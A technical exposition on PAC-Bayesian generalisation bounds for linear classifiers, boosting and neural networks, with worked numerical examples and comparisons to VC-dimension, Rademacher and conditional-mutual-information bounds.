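Doubling the Gibbs bound adds a lot when w makes many mistakes on the training set. Suppose that a tenth of the examples have margin −0.1 and the rest have margin 0.1. With μ = 30, the Gibbs bound is 0.147, so the bound on R(w) is 0.29.

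The alternative is to let the margin absorb the noise. This is the smoothing step of the earlier sections, with the margin in place of the smoothing error. We fix a margin γ > 0 and a small probability ε, and set μ = 2q/γ, where Q(q) = ε. The noisy margin yθ′x/(μ‖x‖) differs from the margin of w by a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1/μ, so it exceeds the margin of w by more than γ/2 with probability ε, and falls short by more than γ/2 with the same probability. We apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the loss that equals 1 when the noisy margin is below γ/2.

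- On the training set, an example with margin at least γ has this loss with probability at most ε. The average loss under ρ is therefore at most r_γ + ε, where r_γ is the fraction of training examples with margin below γ.
- On a new example that w misclassifies, the noisy margin reaches γ/2 with probability at most ε, so the loss occurs with probability at least 1 − ε. Hence R(w) is at most the average risk under ρ plus ε.

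Since μ²/2 = 2q²/γ², the result is that R(w) is at most ε + p, where p is the largest number satisfying

kl(r_γ + ε, p) ≤ (2q²/γ² + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The loss depends on θ only through whether yθ′x/‖x‖ is below q, so for a fixed ε one application of the theorem covers every w and every γ. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's version also lets the analyst choose ε after seeing the data, but adds a second logarithmic term to the bound.

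With ε = 0.002, this gives 0.043 when all margins are 0.1, which is worse than the 0.027 from doubling. When a tenth of the examples have margin −0.1, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.29. Langford and Shawe-Taylor expected a single theorem to do well in both cases but did not have one.

Combinations of many simple classifiers, as in boosting, suit a different prior. Suppose h₁, …, h_M are classifiers with values ±1, and the combined score is Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(x), with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The posterior draws k of the classifiers independently according to the weights and averages their outputs, while the prior draws them uniformly. The mean of this average is the combined score, so the smoothing adds no error to the score. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is at most k ln M. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average has the wrong sign with probability at most exp(−kγ²/2) on an example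 whose score, times its label, is γ. For M = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and k = 1,300, this probability is 0.0015, the divergence is at most 8,980, and the Gibbs bound for 50,000 examples is about 0.17. These margins are normalised by the sum of the weights and the largest output instead of the two Euclidean lengths. The prior changes with the geometry here, as it did when the cross-polytope needed a prior on its corners and the sphere needed a Gaussian prior.

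The common requirement is that the randomised score stays close to a fixed value. *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) turns this requirement into a general method that covers linear prediction, boosting and single-hidden-layer networks with the error function erf as activation. Suppose a hidden unit outputs the sign of θ′x, with weights θ drawn from N(v, I/2). Its mean output is exactly erf(v′x/‖x‖), so a network of erf units can be the average of a network of random sign units.

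### Perturbing the weights of a network

The output of a deep network depends on its weights in a more complicated way. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use the margin to tolerate noise in all the weights at once. Their networks have L layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, at most h units per layer, and the ReLU activation max(t, 0) between layers. Inputs have length at most B. The network f_w gives every class a score, and the unnormalised margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

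Let u be a random perturbation of the weights w, and suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, no score changes by γ/4 or more on any possible input. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all such w,

R(f_w) ≤ r_γ(f_w) + 4√((KL(w + u, π) + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where KL(w + u, π) is the divergence of the distribution of w + u from the prior, and r_γ is again the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ.

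The proof restricts the posterior to perturbations that change every score by less than γ/4. Since these have probability at least 1/2, the restriction raises the divergence from KL to at most 2(KL + 1). Each remaining perturbation changes every margin by less than γ/2. So if f_w misclassifies an example, every perturbed network has a margin below γ/2 on it, and if a perturbed network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, f_w has a margin below γ on it. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem at margin γ/2 therefore bounds the error of f_w in terms of the divergence and the fraction of training examples on which f_w has a margin below γ. The bound has no term for the probability ε that appears in the linear case.

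The drawback is that the noise must be harmless on every input simultaneously. For a linear classifier in N dimensions with unit inputs, the largest change in the score is the length of the noise vector, about σ√N for noise N(0, σ²I). Keeping it below γ/2 requires σ = γ/(2√N) and a divergence of 2N/γ². For images of 784 pixels and γ = 0.1 this is 156,800, which is too large for a useful bound with 50,000 examples. Treating each example separately required a divergence of about 1,660.

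For networks, Neyshabur and colleagues control the largest change with a perturbation bound. If the perturbation Uᵢ of each layer satisfies ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖/L, then for every input x

‖f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)‖ ≤ eB (Πᵢ‖Wᵢ‖) Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

To see this, let Δᵢ be the length of the change in the output of layer i. Layer i + 1 multiplies the earlier change by W_{i+1} + U_{i+1} and adds the effect of U_{i+1} on the unperturbed output, whose length is at most B‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ‖. The ReLU function never lengthens a difference. Hence

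Δ_{i+1} ≤ (1 + 1/L)‖W_{i+1}‖Δᵢ + ‖U_{i+1}‖ B‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ‖,

and induction gives the claim, since (1 + 1/L)^L ≤ e.

The rest of the proof chooses the noise. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, so one can assume that all layers have the same operator norm β. The prior and the perturbation are both Gaussian with variance σ² for every weight. With probability at least 1/2, all the ‖Uᵢ‖ are at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)), and the perturbation bound then determines how large σ may be for a given γ. The allowed σ depends on β, which the prior cannot know, so they take a union bound over a grid of values. The divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), and the final extra term in the bound is, up to a constant,

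√( [B²L²h ln(Lh) Πᵢ‖Wᵢ‖² Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖² + ln(Ln/δ)] / (γ²n) ).

The bound depends explicitly on the width h but not on the number of weights. Its numerical value is also far too large to be useful. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, so that L = 2, the constants in the proof give a divergence of about 36 million, even if BΠᵢ‖Wᵢ‖ = γ and both matrices have rank one. With 55,000 examples, the extra term is then about 100, where anything above 1 is vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues describe numerically optimised bounds as much tighter than theirs, and note that Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky have since used covering numbers to prove a strictly better norm-based bound.

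### Noise that fits the network

Adding equal noise to every weight makes the divergence larger than necessary, because a trained network is much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Suppose a network has a million weights with ‖w‖² = 1,000, and 1,000 sensitive weights tolerate noise of variance only 0.01 while the others tolerate variance 1. If the prior and posterior both have variance 0.01 for every weight, the divergence is 1,000/0.02 = 50,000. If the prior instead has variance 1 for every weight, and the posterior has variance 0.01 for the sensitive weights and 1 for the rest, then ‖w‖²/2 contributes 500 and each sensitive weight adds ½(0.01 − 1 + ln 100) ≈ 1.8, for a total of about 500 + 1,800 = 2,300. The posterior may depend on the data, so the analyst can identify the sensitive weights after training.

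Yi and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. They keep the margin lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues and its condition on the perturbation, but choose the posterior covariance to minimise the divergence. The solution has a closed form in terms of a sensitivity matrix, which measures how strongly the output reacts to perturbations of the weights. With this approach, concentration inequalities for vector lengths replace the estimate of ‖Uᵢ‖. The sensitivity matrix can be given a structure that suits the architecture, such as diagonal, low-rank or circulant. The theory recovers several earlier bounds as special cases and gives tighter ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. It still requires the noise to be harmless on all inputs at once.

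*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* gives up the margin altogether. Let m be the mean of ρ, and for each example let J be the loss at m minus the average loss under ρ, known as the Jensen gap. Adding and subtracting terms shows that

R(m) − r(m) = (E_ρ[R] − E_ρ[r]) + (E[J] − (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ).

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first bracket. The second is a generalisation gap for the function J instead of the loss. For squared error and noise N(0, σ²I), J = −σ²‖x‖², and the second bracket is σ² times the error in estimating the mean of ‖x‖². This error shrinks as n grows, even if J does not shrink. The worst-case estimate for Lipschitz processes, which led to the rate n^(−1/4), did not shrink with n unless J did.

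In general J depends on m, so the bound must hold for all means at once. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-draa and Giguère bound the supremum over a ball of radius R₀ using Rademacher complexity and a comparison inequality due to Talagrand. For noise of a fixed size σ, the penalty is of order R₀σ/√n times a measure of flatness, plus a term of order σ²/√n. They compute the flatness on the training sample from the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz and smooth in the scores, that the scores are bounded for each fixed predictor, and that J is uniformly bounded.

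These assumptions exclude the 0–1 loss, but a bound for a smooth loss that is never below the 0–1 loss also bounds the classification error. In return, the method covers regression and unbounded losses, and the bound can use the same loss that gradient descent minimises. A margin loss is a step function, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Another margin approach, by Arindam Banerjee and colleagues, leaves a term for the probability that noise destroys the margin, and that term does not vanish as n grows.

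### Computed guarantees

Norm-based formulas omit constants, but one can also calculate the numerical value of a PAC-Bayesian bound for a trained network. John Langford and Rich Caruana did this in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, did it for networks with hundreds of thousands to millions of weights. They trained the networks on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9.

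They first trained each network by stochastic gradient descent until it made almost no training errors. Then they placed a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the means and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayesian bound. The prior was Gaussian, with a single variance λ for all weights that they chose from a grid. Its mean was the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the data.

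The choice of the prior's mean has a large effect on the divergence. The starting weights of the smallest single-layer network have a squared length of about 580. At λ = e⁻⁶, where the optimisation began, a prior centred at zero would add about 117,000 to the divergence for these weights alone. A prior centred at the starting weights adds only a term for how far the weights move during training.

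To evaluate the final bound, they estimated the randomised network's training error from 150,000 draws of the weights, allowed for the error in this estimate, and used a binary-kl bound. The guarantees hold with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | Divergence | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, true | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
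| 1,200, true | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 600 + 600 + 600, true | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 1,200 + 1,200, true | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| 600, random | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | above 1 |

The errors are those of the randomised network. For true labels the bounds are five to seven times the test error, but they are well below 0.5, and a network with five times as many weights has a bound only 1.4 times as large. The last row uses the same architecture as the first, but with labels assigned by coin tosses. Plain training still fitted these labels with 0.7% errors, but the divergence is 39 times as large and the bound is vacuous.

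A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to a description of the predictor in 5,144/ln 2, or about 7,400 bits, which is less than one kilobyte for 471,000 weights. This connects Langford and Caruana's idea of broad noise to compression. If a data-independent code describes a classifier in b bits, a prior that gives the classifier weight 2^(−b) yields a divergence of b ln 2. When the classifier makes no training errors, the binary-kl bound is below 1/2 only if b ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ) < n ln 2, so the description must take fewer bits than there are training examples. Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes 15 million bits, so the compression has to be drastic, and the bound then applies to the compressed network.

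*Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits Dziugaite and Roy, and later María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with popularising PAC-Bayesian theory for randomised networks. The paper derives its own bounds through certifiable surrogates. A surrogate can help because if two classifiers disagree on a fraction a of new inputs, their risks differ by at most a. For example, if a compressed network has a certified risk of 0.05 and disagrees with the original on at most 2% of new inputs, the original has a risk of at most 0.07. Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels.

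Language models add two problems. Their usual loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next word or word fragment, has no upper limit, and consecutive words in a text are not independent. To limit the loss, one can mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. With 50,000 possible fragments and a mixing weight of 1%, the loss never exceeds ln(5,000,000) = 15.4, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.01. To handle the dependence, one can treat each document as one example, with its average loss. Suppose a code describes the model in a million bits and there are 10 million independent training documents. The square-root form then adds 15.4 × √(693,000/20,000,000) ≈ 2.9 to the training loss. A training loss of 4 would give a bound of 6.9, which is far above the training loss but not vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of ln 50,000 = 10.8. With 100 million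 bits the added term would be 29, and the bound would be useless.

### What such a number certifies

Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 0.161 applies to a network that draws new weights for each image, not to the network found by gradient descent, which has a test error of 0.018. Doubling the bound, as with linear classifiers, gives 0.32 for the majority vote of all the random networks. That vote is not equivalent to the network with the mean weights, because the output is not linear in the weights. Simeone and Romano (2025) stress in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that generalisation bounds do not provide a usable measure of uncertainty for a single input.

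Dziugaite and Roy's bound also gives a weaker guarantee than a test set does. An ordinary confidence bound from their 10,000 held-out images puts the error at about 3%. A training-set bound is useful in practice mainly when no examples can be spared for testing. Their result is therefore interesting for what it might explain.

They argue that a bound must be non-vacuous to explain generalisation, and their working hypothesis is that gradient descent finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. The table supports this in part. Their bound differs between true and random labels, whereas a bound that depends only on the architecture is the same for both. The original trained weights also lie well inside the region that the optimised noise covers, except with random labels. However, the experiment does not show that training leads to such regions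 in general, and the bound of 0.16 is still far above the error of 0.03.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, object more generally that applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence unchanged, and therefore also the bound on the generalisation gap. For example, one can multiply the output of every network by a fixed rule c that assigns +1 or −1 to every possible image. If c is irregular, the resulting classifiers look absurd to a person. Yet the transformed posterior from the table's first row would still have a divergence of 5,144 from the transformed prior, and the bound on its gap would be the same.

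If c is irregular, the transformed networks misclassify about half of the digits under their true labels, and the total bound exceeds 1/2. Multiplying all the labels by c as well returns the training error to 0.028 and the bound to 0.161. These labels would look random to anyone who does not know c, and the ordinary prior would give a vacuous bound for them. The small divergence on real digits therefore reflects a match between the labels and the prior, and the theorem does not explain why Gaussian weights in a ReLU network match images of digits.

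The random-label experiment is still meaningful despite this objection, because the prior has to be fixed before the data arrive, and nobody can fix in advance a rule c that agrees with later coin tosses. The contrast between 0.161 and a vacuous bound is therefore a fact about the digits and this prior together. The objection does refute the stronger reading, that the divergence measures an intrinsic simplicity of the trained network. Ebtekar and colleagues trace the match to an inductive bias that no theorem of this kind can supply, and they propose a preference for short programs with access to existing information. They cite six papers from 2017 to 2024 with indications that bounds of this general type apply to practical networks, and five with negative results, and consider the matter unsettled.

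The computed bounds may be looser than necessary because many settings of the weights give the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the divergence between distributions on the weights. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and a prior and noise of variance 1, the divergence rises from 1 to about 50. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether this symmetry can be used to tighten such bounds.

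*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) cites a result by Clare Lyle and colleagues that mapping two distributions through the same function never increases the divergence between them, and gives the exact size of the decrease. Since the risk depends only on the function a network computes, the PAC-Bayes theorem holds with the divergence between the distributions on functions, which is at most the divergence between the distributions on weights.

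Reordering the 600 hidden units of a single-layer network, together with their weights, does not change its output. If the prior treats all hidden units alike, we can replace the posterior with an equal mixture of its 600! reordered copies without changing the errors. If the copies hardly overlap, this lowers the divergence by ln(600!) ≈ 3,240. The reduction does not carry over to Dziugaite and Roy's divergence of 5,144, because their prior is centred on a particular random starting point and so does not treat the units alike. They still suspect that these symmetries make the true bounds substantially smaller, especially for larger networks, which have many more of them.

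## VC dimension and Rademacher complexity compared with PAC-Bayes

The PAC-Bayesian bounds for linear classifiers and networks depend on the individual classifier through the divergence between a distribution around it and the prior, whereas bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity have the same error term for every classifier in the class.

### One error term for the whole class

Let Π(m) be the largest number of different labellings that a class of classifiers can produce on m points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in the class satisfies

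R(f) ≤ r(f) + √(8(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n).

If the class has VC dimension d, ln Π(2n) is at most d ln(2en/d), so the error term is of order √(d ln(n/d)/n) for every distribution of the data. A finite VC dimension is also necessary for such a guarantee. *Learning Sparse Low-Threshold Linear Classifiers* (2012) uses the standard lower bound that, with far fewer than d/ε² examples, for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its risk exceeds the best risk by ε with probability above 1/64.

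The Rademacher bound applies to a loss in [0, 1] that is a Lipschitz function of the score f(x), with constant L. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class F satisfies

R(f) ≤ r(f) + 2L Radₙ(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof uses bounded differences, symmetrisation and contraction, as does the proof of the small-ball theorem. For classifiers with values ±1 and the 0–1 loss, the Lipschitz constant L is 1/2.

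The VC term depends only on the class and n. The Rademacher term also depends on the distribution of the objects, and an analyst can estimate it from the sample by drawing random signs. Both terms bound the largest generalisation gap in the class, whereas a PAC-Bayesian error term can be small for one posterior and large for another.

### Thresholds on a line

The threshold classifier f_t labels a number x as +1 if x > t and as −1 otherwise. The class of all such classifiers has VC dimension 1 because a single point can get either label, but no threshold gives +1 to x and −1 to x′ when x < x′.

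Fix any prior π on t and consider the points 1, …, N. The intervals [k, k + 1), for k from 1 to N − 1, are disjoint, so at least one of them has prior probability q ≤ 1/(N − 1). Let the data consist of the point k with label −1 and the point k + 1 with label +1, each with probability 1/2. A threshold inside the interval has risk 0, and any other has risk 1/2. A posterior with average risk at most 1/4 must therefore give the interval probability at least 1/2, and so

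KL(ρ, π) ≥ kl(1/2, q) ≥ ½ ln((N − 1)/4).

A posterior with zero risk has divergence at least ln(N − 1) from the prior. Since N can be arbitrarily large, every fixed prior has a problem on which its bound is vacuous. This problem is nevertheless very easy, because after n examples the learner has seen both points with probability 1 − 2^(1−n), and then every threshold without training errors has zero risk.

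The divergence in a PAC-Bayesian bound can be large when data points lie close together. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* considers classifiers that threshold measurements between 0 and 1, puts a uniform prior on the thresholds, and groups those that label the training patterns identically. If the posterior is the prior restricted to one such group, the divergence for one measurement is the logarithm of one over the length of the gap between two neighbouring data points. This is 9.2 for a gap of 1/10,000 and 69 for a gap of 10⁻³⁰.

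### No learning algorithm escapes

The interval argument chooses the prior before the distribution, but the PAC-Bayes theorem allows the prior to depend on the distribution. A point mass on a threshold in the right interval would then give a divergence of zero. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that letting the prior depend on the distribution does not help in general.

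Their result reads as follows. For every sample size n, every algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior, and every number K, there is a distribution that some threshold classifies perfectly, such that for every prior, including priors that depend on this distribution, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(ρ, π) > K or E_ρ[R] > 1/4.

The hard distribution must depend on the algorithm. If the distribution of x is continuous and known, any threshold disagrees with one of the distribution's 100 percentiles on at most 1% of the probability mass. If an algorithm picks the best of these 100 thresholds and the prior is uniform over them, the posterior has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from the prior.

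The proof uses Ramsey theory, the part of combinatorics that finds regular patterns in large structures. A large enough domain contains a large subset on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost only on the order and labels of the examples, not on their values. The hard distribution is uniform on this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. If the learner succeeds, the probability that a draw from ρ predicts +1 must jump somewhere between low and high values of x. Moving one example moves the jump. That example has many equally likely positions, and no prior is close to the posteriors for most of them.

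A learner that returns the largest training point with label −1 shows the effect. Let x be uniform on 1, …, N with the true threshold at N/2. The average posterior is the prior that minimises the mean divergence, which then equals the entropy of the returned point, about 1 + ln(N/n). For n = 100 and N = 10¹² this is about 24, although the expected risk is about 1%.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The theorem applies the logarithm n times to the domain size, so the bound becomes large only when that size is a tower of exponentials. A 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and this count falls below 1 after four logarithms. A uniform prior on these values has divergence at most 64 ln 2 ≈ 44.4 from any single threshold. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the binary-kl form then gives a risk bound of 0.0053. Livni and Moran call the weak dependence on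 the domain perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

### A prior from a ghost sample

A prior that depends on the data in a restricted way fixes this. We can add a hypothetical second sample of n examples from the same distribution, called a ghost sample, and arrange the 2n examples in n pairs, each with one training example and one ghost example. Given the pairs, each member is equally likely to be the training example, as if a separate fair coin toss had decided each pair. A prior that depends on the pairs but not on the tosses is valid, because the tosses alone provide the randomness for the exponential-moment condition.

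For thresholds the prior needs only the 2n objects, without their labels. Thresholds can label 2n distinct points in exactly 2n + 1 ways. Let the index set be these labellings, with the uniform prior. For a labelling g, let r(g) and r′(g) be its error rates on the training and ghost samples. Their difference is an average of n terms with random signs and absolute values at most 1, so the coin tosses satisfy

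E[exp(λ(r′(g) − r(g)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)).

By the change-of-measure inequality, with W the average under the prior of exp(λ(r′(g) − r(g)) − λ²/(2n)), all thresholds t satisfy

λ(r′(f_t) − r(f_t)) − λ²/(2n) − ln(2n + 1) ≤ ln W.

Now average over the ghost sample and keep the training sample fixed. The ghost error r′(f_t) becomes the risk R(f_t), and Jensen's and Markov's inequalities control the right-hand side. With the best λ, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t,

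R(f_t) ≤ r(f_t) + √(2(ln(2n + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n).

For n = 10,000 the divergence is 9.9, for any distribution and any spacing of the data. Nobody has to collect the ghost sample, because the count is at most 2n + 1 for every possible ghost sample. The table gives the error term for all thresholds at once, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Error term |
|---|---|
| VC inequality of 1971 | 0.107 |
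| Rademacher bound, complexity estimated by counting labellings | 0.055 |
| PAC-Bayes with the ghost-sample prior | 0.051 |
| Rademacher bound, exact complexity | 0.028 |

The last row uses the fact that, for distinct points, the Rademacher complexity of thresholds is 2/n times the expected maximum of an n-step random walk, or about 1.6/√n, with no logarithm. The uniform prior treats the 2n + 1 labellings as unrelated, although neighbouring ones differ at a single point, and chaining uses this similarity.

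### From thresholds to every VC class

The same proof works for any class if Π(2n) replaces 2n + 1. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds Π(2n) by showing that a class of VC dimension d produces at most Σ_{k≤d} C(m, k) labellings of m points.

A short induction proves the stronger result that every set A of labellings of m points shatters at least |A| subsets of the points, where shattering a subset means producing all its labellings. The empty subset counts, which settles the case m = 0. For larger m, split A by the label of the last point into two sets of labellings of the other m − 1 points. By induction, these two sets together shatter at least |A| subsets, counting a subset twice if both shatter it. The double count is correct because A then shatters that subset both with and without the last point. If the VC dimension is d, every shattered subset has at most d points, so |A| ≤ Σ_{k≤d} C(m,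 k).

The divergence is therefore at most d ln(2en/d) for 2n ≥ d. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 86 and the error term is 0.13.

*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) traces priors of this kind to Jean-Yves Audibert's 2004 doctoral thesis and to Catoni's monograph. For classifiers with a margin, Catoni uses a longer extended sample of (k + 1)n points and counts step functions instead of labellings. Grünwald and colleagues put the prior on the learner's possible outputs. They construct an empirical risk minimiser that breaks ties consistently, so that its labels on the 2n points determine its output, and obtain a divergence of d ln(2n). Their argument also covers compression schemes, in which k training examples determine the classifier. The divergence is then at most k ln(2n), because the prior can be uniform over the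 choices of k examples from the 2n.

An equal mixture of a ghost-sample prior and a fixed prior is also a valid prior, so an analyst need not choose between them. The posterior's KL divergence from the mixture is at most ln 2 larger than the smaller of its divergences from the two priors.

### Conditional mutual information

Averaged over samples, the best ghost-sample prior leads to the conditional mutual information (CMI) of a learning algorithm, introduced in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020). CMI is the mutual information between the algorithm's output and the coin tosses that choose the training examples, given all 2n examples. It measures how well someone who sees the output and all 2n examples can tell which of them the learner trained on. For a loss in [0, 1], the expected generalisation gap is at most √(2 CMI/n).

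The ordinary mutual information between sample and output is infinite for a deterministic learner whose output has a continuous distribution. The conditional version is at most n ln 2, as Chu and Raginsky note, because that is the entropy of n fair coin tosses. The bound is useful only if the conditional mutual information is much smaller than n. If a learner returns the sample mean of Gaussian data, the 2ⁿ possible choices from the pairs almost surely have different means, so the output determines every coin toss. The conditional mutual information is then exactly n ln 2, and the bound on the expected gap is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous for a loss in [0, 1].

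Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026, *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*) study this learner with a truncated squared error, for which the usual PAC-Bayesian bound is infinite for every prior. They split the sample into blocks and, for each block, measure how far the output's distribution given that block alone diverges from the prior. With blocks of one example, and the true distribution of the sample mean as the prior, the divergences add up to about 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality the expected gap is then at most about 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for n = 10,000. This guarantee holds only on average over samples. Frey and colleagues prove that, in general, a high-probability bound of this type that depends logarithmically on 1/δ cannot be guaranteed to vanish faster than 1/ln n, even when the average version vanishes like 1/√n.

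### KL balls and Rademacher complexity

One can also derive PAC-Bayesian bounds from Rademacher complexity. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008) observe in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* that the average loss E_ρ[ℓ(θ)] is linear in ρ. A set of posteriors therefore defines a class of linear functions, and we can consider the Rademacher complexity of the KL ball of all ρ with KL(ρ, π) ≤ K.

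The answer depends on the strong convexity of the divergence, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a squared distance. Let ρ̄ = αρ + (1 − α)ρ′ be a mixture of two posteriors. Expanding the logarithms gives

αKL(ρ, π) + (1 − α)KL(ρ′, π) − KL(ρ̄, π) = αKL(ρ, ρ̄) + (1 − α)KL(ρ′, ρ̄).

By Pinsker's inequality, the two divergences on the right are at least ½‖ρ − ρ̄‖₁² and ½‖ρ′ − ρ̄‖₁² respectively, where ‖·‖₁ is the integral of the absolute difference of the densities. The right-hand side is therefore at least ½α(1 − α)‖ρ − ρ′‖₁².

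Legendre duality turns this lower limit on the curvature of the divergence into an upper limit on the curvature of its dual, the logarithm of the average exponential:

ln E_π[exp(g + h)] ≤ ln E_π[exp(g)] + E_{π_g}[h] + ½ sup|h|².

This is also Hoeffding's lemma applied to h under the Gibbs distribution π_g. Starting from g = 0, we add the terms λεᵢ(ℓᵢ(θ) − ½)/n one at a time. The middle term averages to zero over the random signs, and each addition contributes at most λ²/(8n²). The change-of-measure inequality then bounds the Rademacher complexity of the KL ball by K/λ + λ/(8n), which equals √(K/(2n)) for the best λ.

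Inserting this into the Rademacher bound gives, for all ρ in the ball,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + √(2K/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For K = 50, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added terms total 0.112, while the direct PAC-Bayesian argument with λ chosen for this K gives 0.051. Most of the difference comes from symmetrisation, which doubles the complexity term. The bound published by Kakade and colleagues holds for all ρ without a fixed K and contains no ln n. Its main term is 4.5√(max{KL(ρ, π), 2}/n), which brings the total to 0.33. They made little effort to optimise the constants.

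The divergence is one of many dependence measures that give generalisation bounds. *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (Lugosi and Neu, 2022) shows that any strongly convex measure of how much the output depends on the sample gives a bound of order 1/√n on the expected gap, provided the loss is bounded in the matching dual norm. For mutual information, this condition involves the second moment of the largest centred loss over all predictors, so no exponential moment is needed. The paper's p-norm divergences suit heavy-tailed losses, and its Wasserstein distance bound suits very smooth ones.

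### The margin example again

For linear classifiers, half the squared length of the weight vector replaces the KL divergence. It equals the KL divergence of N(w, I) from N(0, I) and is strongly convex with respect to Euclidean distance. For weight vectors and objects of length at most 1, Kakade and colleagues' result gives Radₙ ≤ 1/√n. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) gives lower bounds that match such estimates up to constants.

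To use this for classification with a fixed margin γ, replace the 0–1 loss by a function of the margin that equals 1 below zero, 0 above γ, and falls linearly in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, so

R(w) ≤ r_γ(w) + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where r_γ(w) is again the fraction of training examples with margin below γ. For weight vectors of other lengths, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, what matters is the ratio of the norm to the margin.

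With 50,000 examples, all with margin 0.1, and δ = 0.05, the Rademacher bound is 0.095. The version by Kakade and colleagues that holds for all margins at once gives 0.19. The PAC-Bayesian bound for the same classifier is 0.027 and needs no margin fixed in advance. The Rademacher bound would need about 620,000 examples to reach 0.027.

The advantage disappears when the training error is large. If a tenth of the examples have margin −0.1, the Rademacher bound is 0.195 and the better of the two PAC-Bayesian bounds is 0.20. The binary-kl form gains much less at an error rate of 10% than near zero, while the Rademacher error term is the same in both cases.

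### Slow and fast rates

An error term of order 1/√n is called a slow rate, and one of order 1/n a fast rate. The binary-kl form gives a fast rate only if the empirical risk is close to zero, which is impossible when some labels are wrong at random. If each label agrees with a true threshold with probability 1 − p, for some p < 1/2, then every classifier has risk at least p, and the binary-kl form gives an error term of order √(p KL/n).

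Comparing each threshold with the best one, f*, removes most of this noise. If f and f* disagree on a fraction μ of the objects, their losses differ by ±1 there and by 0 elsewhere. The difference has mean (1 − 2p)μ and second moment μ, so the second moment is at most 1/(1 − 2p) times the excess risk. This is an example of the Bernstein condition,

E[(ℓ_f − ℓ_{f*})²] ≤ B (E[ℓ_f − ℓ_{f*}])^β for all f in the class,

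where ℓ_f is the loss of f on a random example. Losses in [0, 1] always satisfy it with β = 0 and B = 4. Squared error on a bounded range satisfies it with β = 1.

Grünwald and colleagues combine the condition with ghost-sample priors and obtain an error term of order (KL/n)^{1/(2−β)}, up to very small logarithmic factors. For noisy thresholds β = 1, and the rate is ln(n)/n. With p = 0.1 and the constants of their theorem, the expected gap of the empirical risk minimiser is at most 0.036 for n = 10,000 and 0.0005 for n = 1,000,000. The slow bound √(2 ln(2n + 1)/n) gives 0.045 and 0.0054. The high-probability version of their theorem adds a term of order ln(1/δ)/√n. A term of order 1/√n is unavoidable, because even the empirical risk of a single fixed classifier fluctuates by about that much, but the constant in their term makes the bound vacuous at n = 10,000.

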